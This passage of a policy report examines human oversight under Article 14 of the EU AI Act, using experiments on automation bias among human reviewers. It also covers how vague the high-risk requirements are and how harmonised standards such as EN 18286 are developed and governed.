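Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the reviewer at the university to do five things:

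1. Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. She should know that about five in six flags are wrong, and be able to notice if the number of flags doubles after an update.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Training could include cases in which a convincing flag was wrong.
3. Interpret the output correctly. If the tool shows a score of 87, she must know whether that means an 87% chance of cheating, which here it almost certainly does not.
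4. Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the tool at all. She needs a button that dismisses a flag, and a way to withdraw one she has already confirmed.
5. Intervene in the tool's operation or stop it safely. If it starts flagging everybody, the university must be able to switch it off without ending the exam.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these abilities into design questions for hiring tools, and many of the questions would also suit an exam tool. One is whether overseers can correct outputs in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. Another is whether the tool uses "frictional AI", which deliberately makes users pause before they accept a recommendation.

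For remote biometric identification, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception is a large one, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. One reviewer is enough under Article 14 for the exam tool, even if it compares each student's face with an enrolment photograph, because confirming that someone is who they claim to be does not count as remote identification.

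### Do reviewers correct faulty advice?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had no help from AI, some saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed in a real task.

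The professionals followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and had shown them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Awareness and explanations, both of which Article 14 relies on, did not prevent the bias from affecting decisions.

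Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, however, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. So people can ignore much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that includes continuous monitoring of outcomes.

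A US experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white candidates and two from one other racial group were about equally qualified. Without AI, participants chose both groups at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they chose a white majority about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only candidates from the other group. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

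These participants were not professional recruiters, and the study's design made it easy to agree with the AI. The candidates were so evenly matched that following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single case, and the discrimination showed only across many decisions. The same problem arises for human oversight under Article 14. A reviewer who sees one flag at a time may never notice that the exam tool flags some students eight times as often as others, so she or someone else at the university also needs the overall figures.

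Other experiments have tested whether people correct plain errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (51% of those that were false positives) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed an error without changing their own rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task and corrected the AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. This suggests that dismissing a flag in the exam tool should take no more clicks than confirming it.

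If the exam reviewer performed like the *EduPanel* experts, she would clear about 252 of the 495 honest students and confirm the flags against the other 243. She would also confirm the flags against about 86 of the 95 students who cheated, so roughly three-quarters of the students she found guilty would be innocent. Requiring two reviewers to confirm each flag would reduce the number of innocent students found guilty to about 119, but only if the reviewers made their mistakes independently, and the same ambiguous clip might well mislead both.

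This is an illustration, not a forecast, because judging teaching videos is a different task and a reviewer who knows that most flags are wrong may look harder. Evidence also suggests that professionals do better in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little stake in the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments involve artificial checking tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Experts doing realistic tasks may therefore catch more errors than these figures suggest, but professional status alone did not protect the participants in the Joint Research Centre's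 study.

### Does oversight only shift the blame?

Critics argue that a human reviewer can make a system look safer without making it safer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", where a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. Suppose the university gives one employee eight hours to review all 590 flags. She has less than 50 seconds for each, so she confirms most of them. When a student successfully appeals, the vendor can say that a person made the decision, and the university can blame the employee.

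Defenders of Article 14 can reply that this arrangement does not satisfy it. The duty falls first on the provider, which must design the system for effective oversight, and merely having a reviewer is not enough. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly recommends designs that keep the doctor actively involved in diagnosis, for instance by showing confidence levels and requiring documented confirmation. Article 14(2) also describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite the other requirements. The vendor therefore cannot use a reviewer to excuse 495 false flags that a better design would have avoided.

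The reply is right about the text, but the text lists only what reviewers must be able to do. It doesn't specify how many errors they must catch or set a minimum time per case. The Omnibus also made clear that the Act's general duty to support staff's AI literacy does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of it, although deployers must still assign oversight to people with suitable training. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* observes that the Act does not settle how to divide responsibility when a person and an AI system reach a decision together.

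The word "effectively" gives an inspector some basis for assessing human oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes replacing claims about human involvement with explicit tests of reviewing power. Before selling the tool, the vendor could run such a test by mixing 100 wrong flags with known correct ones, giving reviewers the time they would have in a real exam season, and counting how many of the wrong flags they dismiss. If they dismiss only half, the vendor will find it hard to argue that people can effectively oversee the tool.

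## Are the requirements too vague, and can standards make them precise?

Articles 8 to 15 use many open words, including "effectively". Accuracy must be "appropriate", data "sufficiently representative" and residual risk "acceptable", and the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Critics object for several reasons, and not all of their objections call for the same remedy.

### When has a provider done enough?

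The most practical complaint is that a provider can't tell when it has done enough to comply. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool, for example, ended up with a ratio of 0.86 between women's and men's shortlisting rates, and cannot be sure that this satisfies Article 10. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes organisations struggling to turn abstract duties into tests and documents. This uncertainty can lead cautious vendors to pay for tests that no inspector would have required, and careless ones to stop testing too early.

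Defenders of the wording can answer that no single figure would work for every system. If the Act required at least half of all alarms to be right, it would rule out both settings of the exam tool, even if a flag only led someone to watch a clip. In a surgical robot, many false alarms may be acceptable if the software never misses an artery. Figures would also become outdated. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and any threshold chosen then for language software would probably be useless now.

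EU product law has left the detail to technical standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Other areas of law also rely on open terms such as "reasonable care", but courts have spent decades deciding what that term means, and providers have no such body of judgments for Article 15. So there is good reason to keep numbers out of the Act, but providers still need somebody to supply the detail elsewhere.

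### Could 27 countries read the same words differently?

National authorities will enforce most of the requirements. If the German authority accepted a ratio of 0.86 and the French authority ordered the same tool off the market, the vendor would have to meet the stricter reading everywhere or stop selling in France. To prevent this, Recital 4 of the Omnibus calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

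Article 81 of the Act provides a way to settle such conflicts. If one country's authority restricts a system and another's objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. National courts can also refer questions of interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. But both routes depend on an authority having acted. If an understaffed authority never investigates a system, the others have no decision to object to, so these procedures correct excessive strictness better than neglect.

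### Too demanding, or only unclear?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Act on different grounds, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

She is largely right about the CV-ranking tool. In December 2027 its vendor will have to do nearly everything it would have had to do in August 2026. The Omnibus gave more relief to others, especially makers of machinery. Phrases such as "technically feasible" and "to the best extent possible" also limit many of the duties.

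Those limits make the duties lighter but also less precise, so the complaints that the duties are too heavy and too vague need different remedies. A standard could specify exactly how many of its 60,000 CVs the vendor should check by hand, but if the number were 10,000, the vendor might dislike the precise duty even more than the vague one.

### Two attempts to write the checklist

Researchers have tried to break the text into items that a company or inspector could check. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 8 to 15 wherever a new "shall", "must" or "may" begins a separate statement, producing 111 candidates. It then removes Article 8, statements that only grant permission, statements addressed to bodies such as the Commission, and introductory phrases, leaving 87 requirements.

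Four AI engineers and researchers then sorted the requirements into three types and recorded how confident they were in each choice. Each requirement went to the type with the most votes, weighted by confidence.

| Article | Requirements | Address an AI-specific risk | Prescribe a process | Prescribe a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
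| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **27** | **40** | **20** |

Fewer than a third of the requirements directly address a problem specific to AI. Under most of them, the provider must run a process or produce a document. This is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a test report exists, but a process requirement can still be imprecise. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process, including the duty to judge residual risk acceptable.

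The raters also named the risk behind each requirement they considered AI-specific. Two researchers merged these names into a list of 40 risk sources, including automation bias, data poisoning and mislabelled data. Schnitzer and colleagues present the list as a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to look for other risks. They note that it leaves out distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data.

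The list shows the CV vendor what to check, but not what result to aim for. Sixteen of the 40 entries begin with "inappropriate" or "insufficient", as in "insufficient accuracy", so the checklist keeps the Act's open-ended wording.

The raters all came from the same institution and had backgrounds in AI rather than law. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.69 overall but only 0.61 on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, the judgment that matters most here. The analysis also predates the Omnibus. Three of the 40 risks, all about handling sensitive data, come from the exception that has since moved to Article 4a.

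Buscemi and colleagues attach checks to the requirements. They group the Act's duties under eleven headings: seven principles from the Commission's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They divide each heading into smaller requirements and look for matching checks in international standards, an auditing manual, data protection law and the scientific literature. Each check is either a control, which covers procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. Each check applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

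For robustness, this gives an assessor concrete tests to run, such as injecting faults to see whether the system keeps working. For accuracy, the mapping lists one check, which is whether the system's confidence scores match its actual performance. This check would show whether a score of 87 from the exam tool means an 87% chance of cheating, but not whether a tool whose flags are right only 16% of the time is good enough.

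The section on human oversight is weaker. All seven of its checks are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. The exam tool could pass them even if its reviewers confirmed half of the false flags. The section also includes informed consent and the freedom to switch AI functions off, which Article 14 does not require. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as prescriptive or exhaustive. They illustrate it with a single system from the car industry, which gives little evidence about whether different assessors would reach the same verdict.

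Neither paper has legal force. A company can use them to organise its work, but an inspector may ignore them. Harmonised standards are different.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

The procedure has six steps, most of which the European Commission described in its reply to the Ombudsman:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more European standards organisations to write standards on particular subjects. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national members, first in 2023 and again, with an amended request, in 2025.
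2. **Drafting.** Experts appointed by the national standards bodies write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not draft or vote.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** Anyone may comment on the finished draft in a public enquiry. The national members then vote on it.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard properly covers the legal requirements.
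5. **Publication.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard have legal effect under the Act.
6. **Objection.** Afterwards, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard falls short. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference.

Under the Commission's checklist for the fourth step, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and contain reproducible tests, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reproducible test for "appropriate" accuracy without interpreting the word. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

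An existing international standard may not be an adequate substitute. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management rules. This was partly because international management standards generally define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act focuses on harm to people.

### What a provider gains from a standard

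A provider that follows a published harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

Suppose a future standard on bias required the CV vendor to test at least 2,000 CVs and explain any ratio below 0.90. If the vendor did so and explained its ratio of 0.86, it would be presumed to meet the part of Article 10 that the standard covered. An inspector who disagreed would have to show that the vendor had misapplied the standard or that the standard fell short of the law. The presumption would not extend to cybersecurity or stop a rejected applicant from suing the employer under equal treatment law.

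Harmonised standards are voluntary. Without one, the vendor has to choose its own methods, describe them in the technical file and persuade an inspector that they satisfy the Act. It may borrow methods from international standards or from the two papers above, but it still has to persuade the inspector.

The Commission could also write common specifications itself. Article 41 allows this in certain cases, including when standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards but are harder to ignore, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to develop any but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment.

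### Where the standards stand in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the procedure. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reported that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced this on 19 October.

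EN 18286 covers quality management, which is required by Article 17, not by Articles 8 to 15. It concerns how a company organises its work, such as its procedures for testing and handling data. A vendor could follow it perfectly and still not know whether 0.86 is acceptable.

The standards that could help with that are still to come. They deal with the following subjects:

| Subject | Articles | A question that the standard could settle |
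|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | How should a provider decide that a residual risk is acceptable? |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | How many misread CVs are too many? |
| Bias | 10 | What must a provider do about a ratio of 0.86? |
| Logging, transparency and oversight | 12 to 14 | Must the log show whether a recruiter opened the CV? |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which metrics must the exam tool's vendor report? |
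| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which attacks must a provider simulate before sale? |

None of the standards appears to have been listed in the Official Journal by early December 2026. Outsiders have trouble following the drafts because the standards committee's working documents are confidential. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

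The delay in standards was a main reason the legislators postponed the high-risk requirements. In February 2026, six months before the original start, no standard for the Act had yet been listed in the Official Journal. Every provider would have had to work out for itself how to prove compliance, and many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready to check that proof. The legislators concluded in Recital 2 of the Omnibus that these delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

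The new dates are fixed, so another delay in the standards would not postpone the requirements unless legislators amended the Act again. EN 18286 took about two and a half months to go from CEN-CENELEC's announcement to the Official Journal. At that pace, a bias standard would have to be finished by mid-September 2027 to have legal effect when the rules for hiring tools start on 2 December. Even then, the vendor would have only weeks to apply it to a tool it had probably designed a year earlier.

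Recital 21 of the Omnibus calls for additional standards that combine the AI Act with product law. Makers of AI for regulated products may wait longer for these, because the drafters are to base them on harmonised standards already published in the Official Journal.

Official guidelines could partly clarify the requirements. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would address the complaint about vagueness most directly. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on a separate question, which systems count as high-risk, but it does not appear to have published a final version. The guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027, and the guidance on monitoring after sale is due a month later. The Commission has also said it could issue guidance to compensate for late standards. Guidelines can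 show how the Commission interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts or create a presumption of conformity.

### Should private bodies settle questions of fundamental rights?

Some critics worry more about what would happen if standards did make the requirements precise. If a private committee wrote a bias standard that accepted any ratio above 0.80, its members would in effect decide how much unequal treatment the Act allows. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposes letting standards bodies define ethical values or fundamental rights.

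The European Commission replies that it checks every standard against the law before publishing the reference, and that member states and Parliament can object afterwards. It adds that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part in JTC 21 with EU funding. The consumer body ANEC, for instance, receives on average €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in all fields. These safeguards protect against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act, but they are weaker on points the Act doesn't address. The Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content if the standard fits the law, and both 0.80 and 0.90 might fit.

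A standard precise enough to answer the CV vendor's question would have to make the value judgment that the critics want elected institutions to make. The committee could avoid that judgment by telling providers to choose a threshold and document their reasons, but this would leave the vendor's question unanswered. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, which suggests that this is the likelier outcome. The institute proposes that the Commission use common specifications for questions of safety and fundamental rights that the standards don't cover, and that a new benchmarking institute address those that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

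In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the list of members does not name their employers.

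In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because drafts have no legal effect and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

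Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and holds the standards bodies to account. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have answered them yet.

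*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standard-setting. Parliament and the Council could use it to require standards bodies to publish their minutes and memberships, though it would probably come too late for the first AI standards.
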